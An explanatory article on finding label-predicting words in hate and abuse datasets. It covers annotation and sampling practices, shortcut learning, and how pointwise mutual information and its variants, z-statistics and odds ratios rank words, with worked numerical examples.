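# Words that predict the label in abuse datasets: finding them with pointwise mutual information and judging what they mean

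## Abuse datasets and the words that predict their labels

Social media companies and researchers train programs called classifiers to find hateful or otherwise abusive posts. A classifier learns from an abuse dataset, which is a collection of posts that people have labelled, for example as hateful or not hateful. Some words appear far more often under one label than under the other. A word whose presence in a post predicts the label, whatever the reason, is a lexical cue.

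Some words that predict the abuse label, such as slurs, are obviously related to abuse, but others are not. When Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, listed the words most strongly tied to abuse in one popular Twitter dataset, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" came near the top. They ranked the words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. Such a list takes only minutes to compute but is harder to interpret, because a word may rank high due to how people abuse each other or merely due to how the dataset was put together.

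### Who labels the posts, and what the labels mean

The people who label posts, usually called annotators, range from anonymous crowdworkers to small trained teams. For *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) hired crowdworkers to label 80,000 tweets, with five workers labeling each tweet. The workers came from 114 countries, and 48% were from Venezuela. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) recruited 36 native or near-native speakers and had three of them label each of 540,000 tweets. Both teams used the majority vote as the label. Even the trained annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

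Many dataset builders document less than this. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that 78 had no information on the annotators' backgrounds and 23 had no definition of what the annotators were supposed to find.

When datasets define their labels, "hateful" is usually the narrowest. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or aims to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. "Offensive" then covers rude, profane or insulting language that does not attack anyone for belonging to a group.

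Researchers disagree about how "abusive" relates to "offensive". The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats "abusive" as narrower, because it implies an intention to hurt, and places hate speech under both. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, uses one definition for abusive and offensive language. Founta and colleagues began with separate labels for offensive, abusive and aggressive posts, but found that their crowdworkers mixed them up, so they merged all three under "abusive" and kept "hateful" as a separate label.

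The term "toxic" is widely used in large part because of Perspective API, a scoring service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. It will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

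The same label can therefore mean different things in two datasets. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) ran Perspective's toxicity classifier over six datasets. It was worse at detecting "hate speech" in a dataset about immigrants and women than in tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, and worse still in a set of Wikipedia comments. Some of this difference is probably because the label was rare in the Wikipedia data. But after also comparing the written definitions, Fortuna and colleagues judged most of the public datasets incompatible.

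Swear words will predict "abusive" or "toxic" in almost any abuse dataset. Whether they predict "hateful" depends on whether the annotators had a separate "offensive" label for swearing, and on what they considered hate. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, annotators tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist words such as "b\*tch" as merely offensive.

### Why builders search for abuse

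The base rate of a label is the share of posts in a dataset that carry it. On the platforms themselves, the base rates of abuse labels are very low. Founta and colleagues put the share of abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the label. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets on a single day in September 2022 were hateful, on average across eight languages.

The estimate for the same day in *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same team, was 0.7%. Its definition included attacks on political groups, which made up 66% of the hateful tweets in the German sample, so the definition probably explains much of the gap.

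At these rates, random collection wastes most of the annotators' time. Of the 45,000 English tweets in the 2026 audit, each with three independent labels, 114 were hateful, which gives a classifier very little to learn from. Dataset builders therefore search for abuse, most often with keywords, as they did for 73 of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Founta and colleagues kept a random core of 70,000 tweets and added 10,000 that looked likely to be abusive. In equal-sized samples of the two parts, about 4% of the random tweets and almost half of the added ones were labeled abusive or hateful.

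Searching raises the base rate far above its natural level. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain et al., 2025) used a pool of 36 datasets with 1.2 million distinct comments, 20.64% of them labeled "hate". That is about 70 times the rate the 2026 audit found on Twitter.

The base rate also depends on which labels one counts. In the version of the Founta data that *HateCheck* (2020) describes, 5.0% of tweets are hateful and another 27.2% are abusive, so the base rate is 5% for hateful tweets alone and 32% for both together. A keyword search can also return few hateful tweets. Every tweet that Davidson and colleagues sent to their annotators contained a term from a lexicon of hate speech, but only 5% were judged hateful by a majority of their annotators.

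A search also shapes the vocabulary of what it brings in, including words that have nothing to do with abuse.

### Learning a word instead of a meaning

Consider three invented posts:

1. "Women should never be allowed to announce football." (hateful)
2. "My train was late again this morning." (not hateful)
3. "Anyone want to watch the football at mine tonight?" (not hateful)

Suppose someone builds a dataset by searching for sexist remarks about sports presenters and then adding everyday chatter. The dataset will hold hundreds of posts like the remark about women and hundreds like the complaint about the train, but hardly any like the invitation. A classifier trained on it can get nearly every label right by flagging posts that contain "football", without learning to recognize sexism. Testing it on posts held back from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, since "football" predicts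 the label there too. Testing it on the invitation will, because a classifier that relies on "football" will wrongly flag the invitation as sexist.

Something close to this happened with the Twitter dataset that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, in which "football" ranked so high. The dataset contains many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on it and then ran the classifier on 500 randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most about 5% of the 500 were abusive.

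Machine learning researchers call this failure shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. Another is a pneumonia detector that learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token in the image, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. In abuse detection, a shortcut is a word or phrase that a classifier relies on instead of the post's meaning.

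Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a model learns. For words in abuse datasets, it helps to answer three questions separately.

Counting is enough to determine whether a word correlates with the label, and that correlation is all PMI can show. In the invented dataset, "football" clearly correlates with the label, and a high PMI would show it.

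"Football" predicts hate in this dataset because of what the builder searched for. A lexical cue is an artefact when its correlation with the label comes from how the dataset was collected or labelled. Finding the source of the correlation takes evidence beyond the word counts, such as the search terms, the annotators' instructions, or how people use the word elsewhere.

Testing whether a trained model uses the word requires an experiment on the model. For example, one could replace "football" with "tennis" in the invitation and see whether the prediction changes. A classifier may ignore an artefact if other words in the same posts predict the label equally well. It may also rely too heavily on a word that is genuinely linked to hate, and so flag people who quote a slur to object to it.

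Davidson and colleagues report that their classifier misclassified a harmless tweet in which a gay man welcomes the casting of an openly queer actor. They blame the words "gay" and "queer". "Gay" is an identity term, a word that names a social group without being a slur. Their explanation is plausible, but they reached it by reading misclassified tweets and did not report removing the words to see whether the error went away.

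### Counting the errors

Before a program can count words, it splits each post into tokens. A token is usually a word, but it can also be a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. The details of this step affect the counts. Davidson and colleagues, for instance, put every tweet in lower case and reduced words to their stems.

A larger invented dataset has 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and a crude classifier flags every post that contains the token "football".

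| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "football" (flagged) | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Does not contain it (not flagged) | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate of "hateful" is 100/1,000, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 60/150, or 40%. Recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, is 60/100, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48, and is high only when both are high. The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, is 90/900, or 10%.

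The table also shows how strongly the word "football" predicts the label. Of the posts containing it, 40% are hateful, compared with 10% of all posts. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of these two rates, which here is four.

The classifier's accuracy, the share of all posts it gets right, is 87% here, but a program that never flags anything would score 90%. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) warns about the risk of accuracy being misleading in this way. Averages can also hide poor performance on one label. The best classifier of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but for hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51. Many researchers therefore report macro F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores with equal weight. For the football rule, macro F1 is 0.70, because the rule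 scores 0.93 on the harmless posts.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the football rule kept its recall of 60% and its false positive rate of 10% on a platform where 0.29% of posts are hateful. Among 100,000 posts, it would flag 174 of the 290 hateful ones and 9,971 non-hateful ones, so its precision would fall from 40% to under 2%.

Real classifiers showed a similar drop in the HateDay study. Their average precision, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random sample of tweets. The arithmetic just described explains part of that drop. Another part came from offensive posts that attacked no group, which were far more common than hateful ones and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In the 2026 audit, GPT-5.1, a newer large language model from OpenAI, still reached high recall only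 at very low precision.

### Explicit and implicit abuse

How well a classifier can detect abuse from single words depends on the kind of abuse. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, call abuse explicit when its potential to be abusive is unambiguous, as with racial or homophobic slurs, and implicit when the wording does not immediately show it. Implicit abuse often uses sarcasm, stereotypes or code. Some forum users, for example, wrote "skypes" in place of a slur against Jews, so a word that seems to predict the label only because of how the data was collected can turn out to be meant as abuse. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives milder examples, with "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" as explicit abuse and "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" as implicit abuse.

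Wiegand and colleagues estimated how much of the abuse in each of six datasets was explicit by computing the share of abusive posts that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. The share ranged from 32.7% in a set of Facebook posts to 76.9% in a set of Wikipedia comments. These figures are lower bounds on explicit abuse, since no lexicon is complete. The measure also differs slightly from the definitions above. The invented remark about women and football is openly hostile, but it would not count as explicit here because it contains no abusive word.

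They then trained and tested the same type of classifier on each dataset. Its macro F1 was 88.2 (out of 100) on the Wikipedia comments and 70.4 on the Facebook posts, as one would expect if abusive words make the task easier. The Waseem and Hovy tweets did not fit this pattern. Only 44.4% of the abusive tweets contained an abusive word, but the classifier scored 80.5, well above the 71.8 it reached on a dataset where the share was 51.3%. Wiegand and colleagues' explanation was that the classifier had learned to rely on words like "football", not that it had learned to recognize implicit abuse.

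## How pointwise mutual information ranks words against labels

The information theorist Robert Fano published the formula behind Wiegand and colleagues' word list in 1961, under the name "mutual information". Researchers now use that name for the average score over all pairs of outcomes, and call the score of a single pair pointwise mutual information.

*Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied the formula to pairs of words. Psychologists had measured word association by asking a few thousand people to write down a word in response to each of 200 words. Church and Hanks instead counted how often one word came within a few words after another, and compared that with how often chance would predict. In 15 million words of Associated Press stories, "honorary" came shortly before "doctor" 12 times, which gave the pair a score of 11.3. Each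 point is a doubling, so the pair occurred more than 2,500 times as often as chance would predict. "Doctor" also came shortly before "with" 6 times, but "with" is so common that this pair scored only 0.96.

PMI can also pair a word with a label instead of another word. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used PMI this way on datasets for testing whether a program can tell if one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers had read a sentence, such as a photo caption, and written three new ones: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. A simple classifier given only the new sentences picked the right label 67% of the time on one dataset, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. PMI helped show which words predicted the labels. "Nobody"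 and "no" were associated with the false sentences, and so was "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

*Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) applies the same method to hateful posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

### The formula and a worked example

For a word w and a label c, the score is

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

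Here p(w) is the share of posts that contain the word, p(c) is the share that have the label, and p(w, c) is the share that have both. If the word and the label were independent, p(w, c) would equal p(w) × p(c), so the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. A positive score means the two occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and a negative score means they do so less often.

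This is the same as the ratio of two rates in the football example. If p(c | w) is the share of the word's posts that carry the label, then p(w, c) = p(w) × p(c | w), and p(w) cancels:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

Within one dataset, p(c) is the same for every word, so ranking words by their PMI with one label is the same as ranking them by p(c | w), the percentage of posts containing the word that have that label. The ranking does not account for how many posts contain the word.

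Take an invented dataset of 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them hateful, and three words:

| Word | Posts containing it | Hateful posts among them | Share hateful | PMI with "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 100% | 3.32 |
| B | 400 | 200 | 50% | 2.32 |
| C | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 0.58 |

The base rate is 10%, so the score for B is log₂(0.5/0.1) = log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. Using natural logarithms would multiply every score by about 0.69 and leave the ranking unchanged.

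PMI ranks A first, based on five posts. It ranks B second, although B appears in a fifth of the hateful posts and A in only one in 200. Most of the adjustments that researchers make to PMI are meant to rank words like B above words like A.

### Why scores from different datasets do not compare

A word's PMI with a label is highest when every post containing the word carries that label. This maximum is log₂(1/p(c)), where p(c) is the label's base rate. In the example, the maximum is 3.32 bits, which A reaches.

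The ceiling depends only on the base rate, which varies widely between datasets. The table shows the ceiling for four datasets, calculated from the shares of abusive posts that Wiegand and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Abusive posts | Highest possible PMI | PMI of a word with half its posts abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 9.6% | 3.38 | 2.38 |
| Founta tweets | 14.1% | 2.83 | 1.83 |
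| Waseem and Hovy tweets | 35.3% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Facebook posts | 58.1% | 0.78 | −0.22 |

A word that appears only in abusive tweets cannot score above 1.50 in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, while a word that appears in as many harmless tweets as abusive ones scores 1.83 in the Founta dataset. Sorting the two lists together by score would therefore rank the second word above the first. A word with the same even split would have a negative score in the Facebook dataset, where more than half of the posts are abusive.

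Merging labels also lowers the highest PMI a word can have. In the version of the Founta data that *HateCheck* describes, this maximum falls from 4.32 bits for "hateful" alone to 1.64 bits for "hateful" and "abusive" together.

To compare platforms, Ramponi and Tonelli rescaled each platform's scores to run from 0 to 1, then averaged each word's scores across platforms. This lowers the rank of words that score high on only one platform. For example, "RT", which marks a retweet, ranked third on Twitter but was not in the top ten by average score, which included "jews" and "hate".

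The ceiling causes a different problem for the more common label. "Not hateful" has a base rate of 90% in the example, so no word's PMI with it can exceed log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. Suppose a word D appears in 1,000 posts and only 20 of them are hateful, a fifth of the expected number. D is then good evidence that a post is not hateful. Its PMI with "hateful" is −2.32, as far below zero as B's is above it, but its PMI with "not hateful" is only 0.12.

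With two labels, one ranking is the reverse of the other, because a word's hateful and non-hateful shares add up to 100%. The words that most strongly predict the non-hateful label are therefore at the bottom of the "hateful" list, where the differences between scores are easier to see.

### What to count

The formula does not specify what counts as one appearance of a word. The definitions above count posts, so a word that appears ten times in one post counts once. Ramponi and Tonelli's code, now part of the software library Variationist, also counts posts.

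Counting every occurrence instead can give very different results. A word might appear once in each of ten harmless posts and 40 times in a single hateful one. Four-fifths of its occurrences would then be in hateful text, but only one of the 11 posts containing it would be hateful. If hateful posts also make up 10% of all the text, the word's PMI is 3 bits by occurrences and slightly below zero by posts. Counting posts is usually the better match for a classifier that labels whole posts.

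Duplicate posts cause a similar distortion. If five users repost the same hateful message, every unusual word in it will, like A, appear in five posts, all hateful, even though those posts are only one piece of evidence. Ramponi and Tonelli removed duplicates before counting.

The next choice is which unit of text to score. Ramponi and Tonelli used the tokens of BERT, a language model they trained to classify hate speech, because they planned to remove or mask some of the high-scoring tokens in its input. BERT splits words missing from its vocabulary into fragments and marks each fragment that continues a word with "##". The top two tokens on Reddit were "##tar" and "##ded", apparently pieces of the slur "r*tarded". Another high-ranking fragment, "##s", was usually just the plural ending of a rare word.

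Fragments match the model's input, but they are harder for people to judge. When two annotators sorted the top 200 tokens by whether they were potentially hateful or related to a minority identity, ambiguous fragments were a common source of disagreement. Splitting can also help, because it turns "homophobia" into "homo" and "##phobia", which the annotators could judge separately.

In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) studied sentences that doctors had written about patients, and joined multi-word medical terms into single units such as "no_history_of_cancer". Counting "history" alone would have mixed sentences about having had cancer with sentences about never having had it. Abusive posts also contain phrases whose individual words are harmless, and a list of single words will miss these phrases.

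### Minimum counts and negative scores

The simplest way to deal with a word like A is to drop it. Church and Hanks ignored pairs that appeared five times or fewer, because the score is unstable when counts are very small. They called this threshold arbitrary and would have preferred a test of statistical significance. Herlihy and Rudinger excluded words that appeared fewer than five times in their training data. A appears in exactly five posts, so the first rule would drop it and the second would leave it at the top of the list. A minimum count also doesn't change the order of the words that pass it, so a word that appears in six posts, all hateful, would still rank above B under either rule.

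Many researchers also set negative scores to zero, which gives a variant called positive PMI. The usual reason comes from work on word pairs, where it is hard to show that two words occur together less often than chance. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* gives the example of two words that each have a probability of one in a million. They would occur together by chance with a probability of one in a trillion, and showing that a pair is rarer than that would take an enormous amount of text. Positive PMI also avoids scores of minus infinity, which the logarithm of zero would give to every pair that never occurs.

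This reasoning is weaker for labels, because labels are much more common than words. By chance, D would have appeared in about 100 hateful posts, but it appeared in only 20, which is very unlikely to be luck. The reasoning still holds for rare words, because a word that appears in only five posts would have no hateful ones 59% of the time even if it were unrelated to the label. Setting negative scores to zero therefore does no harm when the aim is to list words tied to hate, but it discards good evidence about words tied to harmless posts.

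### Smoothing

Smoothing means adding invented appearances, called pseudo-counts, to the real ones before computing the score. This hardly changes the score of a word with many real appearances, but it moves a rare word's score towards the value the pseudo-counts imply. The textbook appendix gives 0.1 to 3 as the common range for the number added, but Gururangan and colleagues added 100, which they described as aggressive, and Herlihy and Rudinger added 50.

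Adding 100 to each word's count for every label worked as intended in Gururangan and colleagues' data, where three labels of about equal size each had a base rate of about one third. Suppose a word appeared five times there, always with the same label. Its share for that label after the addition is 105/305, or 34%, barely above the base rate. A word that appeared 400 times, half of them with that label, gets 300/700, or 43%. The frequent word now ranks higher, as B should rank above A.

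The same method fails on the invented hate speech data, because only 10% of posts are hateful and adding 100 to each word's count under both labels pulls its hateful share towards one half. The next table compares this with adding pseudo-counts in proportion to the base rates. The last row is a word that appears in a single harmless post.

| Word | Hateful share, no smoothing | Adding 100 to each label | Adding 10 to "hateful" and 90 to "not hateful" |
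|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| B | 50% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| C | 15% | 18.2% | 14.8% |
| In one harmless post | 0% | 49.8% | 9.9% |

With equal pseudo-counts, A is still ahead of B. The word from the harmless post has never appeared in a hateful post, but with the base rate still at 10%, its PMI would be 2.31 bits, almost level with B and far above C. In a real dataset, thousands of words appear only once or twice, so they would outrank most of the words with a real connection to the label.

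Smoothing the label totals in the same way corrects the scores but not the ranking. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 distinct words, and the post counts for all the words sum to 15,000 for hateful posts and 135,000 for the others. Adding 100 for every word and label adds a million to each total, so the base rate in the formula rises from 10% to 47%. The word from the harmless post then scores only 0.08 bits. But p(c) is still the same for every word, so A stays above B, and the word from the harmless post stays above C.

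Pseudo-counts in proportion to the base rates work better. Adding them is like assuming that each word also appeared in 100 ordinary posts, 10 of them hateful. B then comes first with 42%, and A falls just below C. The word from the harmless post ends up almost exactly at the base rate, which is sensible because the data contain almost no evidence about it.

Anyone who applies add-100 smoothing from a paper to another dataset should therefore first check that dataset's label balance and size. A hundred pseudo-counts per label are few compared with the counts of common words in hundreds of thousands of sentences, but many compared with those in a few thousand posts.

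### Normalised and weighted PMI

Two other variants change the formula instead of the counts. Normalised PMI divides the score by −log₂ p(w, c), which is larger for rarer combinations of word and label. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only if the word appears in every post with the label and in no others, so a word can no longer get the top score by appearing in a handful of hateful posts.

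For A, p(w, c) is 5/10,000, so the divisor is 10.97 and the normalised score is 3.32/10.97 = 0.30. For B, the divisor is 5.64 and the normalised score is 0.41.

Weighted PMI multiplies the score by the number of posts that have both the word and the label. Ramponi and Tonelli used this version to keep rare tokens from dominating, and set negative values to zero. Dividing a weighted score by the number of posts in the dataset gives p(w, c) × PMI(w, c), which is the word-label pair's contribution to mutual information in the modern sense.

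| Word | PMI | Normalised PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.32 | 0.30 | 16.6 |
| B | 2.32 | 0.41 | 464 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.12 | 175 |

All three versions rank B above C, but A ranks first by plain PMI, second by normalised PMI and a distant last by weighted PMI.

Weighting can favour common words too much. If a word appears in 6,000 of the 10,000 posts and 660 of those are hateful, its hateful share is 11%, close to the base rate, but its weighted score is about 91, more than five times A's. Weighted PMI suits a search for words that could affect many of a classifier's predictions. Plain PMI with a minimum count suits a search for rarer words, such as coded insults, that a person will then check by reading the posts.

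### Computing the scores with Variationist

Several of these choices are available as settings in Variationist, a free Python library for exploring text datasets (Ramponi, Casula and Menini, 2024). The user supplies a table of posts and names the columns with the text and the label. The user then chooses how to split the text into tokens and whether to score single words, longer sequences or words that occur near each other. The library returns a score for every unit and label and can draw interactive charts. The paper's basic example takes only a few lines of code.

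The "label" can be any information about a post, such as its date or its author's location. Ramponi and colleagues also used the library to compare how annotators from different groups label posts that contain the same word.

The library offers eight kinds of PMI, one for each combination of three options (positive, normalised and weighted). The positive option sets negative scores to zero, and the weighted option multiplies PMI by the word's count under the label. In the published Variationist code, the normalised option rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which differs from the usual definition of dividing PMI by −log₂ p(w, c). Rescaling leaves the order unchanged, so A would still come before B, whereas the usual division reverses them.

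More seriously, the same code computes a label's base rate by dividing the number of posts with that label by the number of word tokens in the whole dataset, when it should divide posts by posts or tokens by tokens. The mismatch adds the logarithm of the average post length under that label to every word's score. If hateful posts average 16 words, every word's PMI with "hateful" is 4 bits too high.

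Plain PMI still ranks words correctly within a label, since all the scores rise by the same amount. The positive option no longer works as intended, because it sets only words with a true PMI below −4 to zero. The weighted option can change the order. If A, B and C each appear at most once in a post, their weighted scores become about 37, 1,264 and 1,375, which puts C first. A word unrelated to the label that appears in 5,000 posts, 500 of them hateful, would score 2,000, higher than all three.

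Removing very common words such as "the" and "of", as the paper's example does, eliminates some but not all of these false leads. The library also includes Ramponi and Tonelli's original score as a separate option, which avoids the problem by dividing post counts by post counts.

### Choosing keywords for a detector

Some researchers use the same ranking to find words that a detector should give weight to, since a high PMI is not in itself a defect. Saravanan (2023) did this in *Leveraging keyword identification for abusive language detection in social online domains*, using chat messages from the video game Dota 2 and posts from Twitter and Reddit. The formula for scoring words against categories came from a 2005 paper by Schneider, so this use of PMI is older than Gururangan and colleagues' search for artefacts.

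One of the words was "ez", short for "easy", which players type to taunt a beaten opponent. It appeared in 1,522 chat messages, and annotators had labelled 1,351 of them implicitly toxic. Only about 6.3% of all messages had that label, so the PMI is about 3.8 bits, close to the maximum of 4.0. In this game "ez" is a useful sign of a taunt, though a general list of swear words would not include it.

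Saravanan then deleted the words in each post that had a negative PMI with its label, and trained BERT on what was left. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, the F1 score for hate speech rose from 0.38 to 0.84.

This gain is probably not real, because the deletion step uses each post's true label. "Ez" has a positive PMI only with "implicitly toxic", so after the deletions it remains almost exclusively in posts with that label, and a classifier can use the word to identify the label. The thesis describes trimming the whole dataset, which suggests that the test posts went through the same step. A detector on a live platform could not do this, because new posts have no labels. Saravanan also tried a version that chose which words to delete without using the posts' labels, and its F1 score for hate speech was only 0.41.

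## Rare words, common words and other measures of association

Minimum counts and smoothing help keep rare words from topping a PMI ranking, but someone has to choose the cutoff or the number of pseudo-counts. A statistical test instead calculates how likely a word's counts would be if the word were unrelated to the label.

### The z-statistic

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, scored words with a standard test statistic:

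z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of posts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those posts that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. The denominator is the typical size of chance variation in p̂. It shrinks as n grows, so if two words have the same p̂ but one appears in four times as many posts, that word's z is twice as large.

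Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one divided by the number of labels, because they believe no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task. Their main dataset had three labels of about equal size, so p₀ was one third. In an abuse dataset with two labels, the same rule gives a p₀ of 0.5, which is misleading when only 10% of posts are hateful. A word that appears in 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, is unrelated to the label, but it would get a z of 25 for "not hateful". In unbalanced data, p₀ should be the label's base rate.

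With p₀ at 0.1, the three words from the invented dataset of 10,000 posts score as follows.

| Word | Posts containing it | Hateful posts among them | PMI with "hateful" | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3.32 | 6.7 |
| B | 400 | 200 | 2.32 | 26.7 |
| C | 2,000 | 300 | 0.58 | 7.5 |

B now comes first by a wide margin, and C moves ahead of A.

The z-statistic also helps with the more common label, where PMI can't rise far above zero. Suppose word E appears in 400 posts, none of them hateful. Its PMI with "not hateful" is 0.15, which is the highest possible value but looks negligible, while its z-statistic is 6.7.

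### Small counts and thousands of tests

A's z of 6.7 is misleading because turning a z into a probability relies on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which describes counts well only when they are large enough. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, gives the usual rule that n × p₀ × (1 − p₀) should be above 5. With a base rate of 10%, that takes at least 56 posts, and A has only five.

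If each of the five posts containing A had a 10% chance of being hateful, the exact probability that all five were hateful would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. For a z of 6.7, the normal distribution gives about one in 100 billion, which is a million times too small. Dunning found such errors throughout work on text, because most words in any vocabulary are rare.

One in 100,000 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a dataset contains thousands of words. Testing 10,000 words against both labels takes 20,000 tests, and at a significance level of 0.01 about 200 of them could pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so here a word needs a probability below 0.01/20,000, or 0.0000005. A fails because its probability is 20 times too high. C passes, at about two in a trillion, although PMI ranks it far below A.

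The hateful share a word needs to pass the test therefore depends on how many posts contain it. A word in 100 posts passes if at least about 28% of them are hateful, while a word in 2,000 posts needs only 13.5%. A word that appears only in hateful posts must appear in at least seven to pass. It would need 21 if half the posts in the dataset were hateful.

These calculations assume that the posts are independent. A phrase that one user repeats in seven hateful posts would pass the test, even though it shows only how that person writes.

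### What the test found that PMI missed

Gardner and colleagues applied the z-statistic to SNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets in which Gururangan and colleagues had found words like "nobody" and "cat". They tested all 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, and found many more significant words than one would expect from a PMI ranking. "For" and "to" had the two highest z-statistics for the "might be true" label. "There" had the highest for the "definitely true" label, and "near" was fifth.

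Such words are so common that even a modest association with one label is very unlikely to be chance. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) shows how the association may arise. To write a sentence that might be true, crowdworkers often added a detail such as "to work" or "on vacation". In a balanced sample of SNLI, about 14,500 pairs had an added function word such as "to" or "for". Of these, 50.5% had the "might be true" label, compared with a third of all pairs, which is a PMI of only 0.6.

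Gardner and colleagues tested whether words with a high z affect trained models' predictions by giving the models single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model trained on SNLI gave the label between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points more probability for the high-z words. On RTE, a similar dataset with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was 2.2 points. The experiment shows that high-z words as a group affect the models' predictions, but an average over 50 words does not reveal the effect of "for" or "to" alone. One-word inputs are also unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge.

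However, a word with a high z may be only weakly associated with the label. In a dataset of a million posts with a 10% base rate, a word that appears in 25,000 posts would pass the same Bonferroni threshold even if only 11% of those posts were hateful. The number of significant words therefore grows with the dataset. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer of them in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole dataset.

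### The odds ratio

The odds ratio measures the strength of an association. Among the posts containing B, 200 are hateful and 200 are not, so the odds of a post being hateful are 1. Among the posts without B, the odds are 800 to 8,800, or 0.091. The odds ratio for B is 1/0.091 = 11.0. For C it is 1.8. For A it is undefined, because A appears in no harmless posts and the calculation divides by zero.

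Unlike PMI, the odds ratio does not depend on the base rate. Suppose the dataset's builder randomly discarded eight of every nine harmless posts, so that half of the remaining posts were hateful. B's PMI would fall from 2.32 to 0.85, but its odds ratio would stay at 11.0. Odds ratios are therefore better than PMI for comparing a word across datasets with different proportions of hateful posts.

The usual fix for a zero is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, which gives A an odds ratio of 99 and puts it back at the top. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) reports the same problem in comparing how Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate spoke about abortion. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the ratio for "April", a less informative word, was higher, at 7.4.

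A confidence interval shows which ratios to trust. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the odds ratio is

SE = √( 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d )

where a, b, c and d are the four counts. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval. For B it runs from 8.9 to 13.6, and for C from 1.6 to 2.1. For A, with 0.5 added to each count, it runs from 5.5 to about 1,800.

PMI can provide nearly the same information. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, worked with the difference between two PMI scores. For labels, this is

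PMI(w, hateful) − PMI(w, not hateful) = log [ p(w | hateful) / p(w | not hateful) ]

B appears in 20% of hateful posts and 2.2% of the others, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 9, compared with an odds ratio of 11. The two ratios are closer for rarer words and almost equal for most words, in which case the interval above applies to the PMI difference too. Valentini and colleagues used this difference to measure gender bias in Wikipedia, where "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones.

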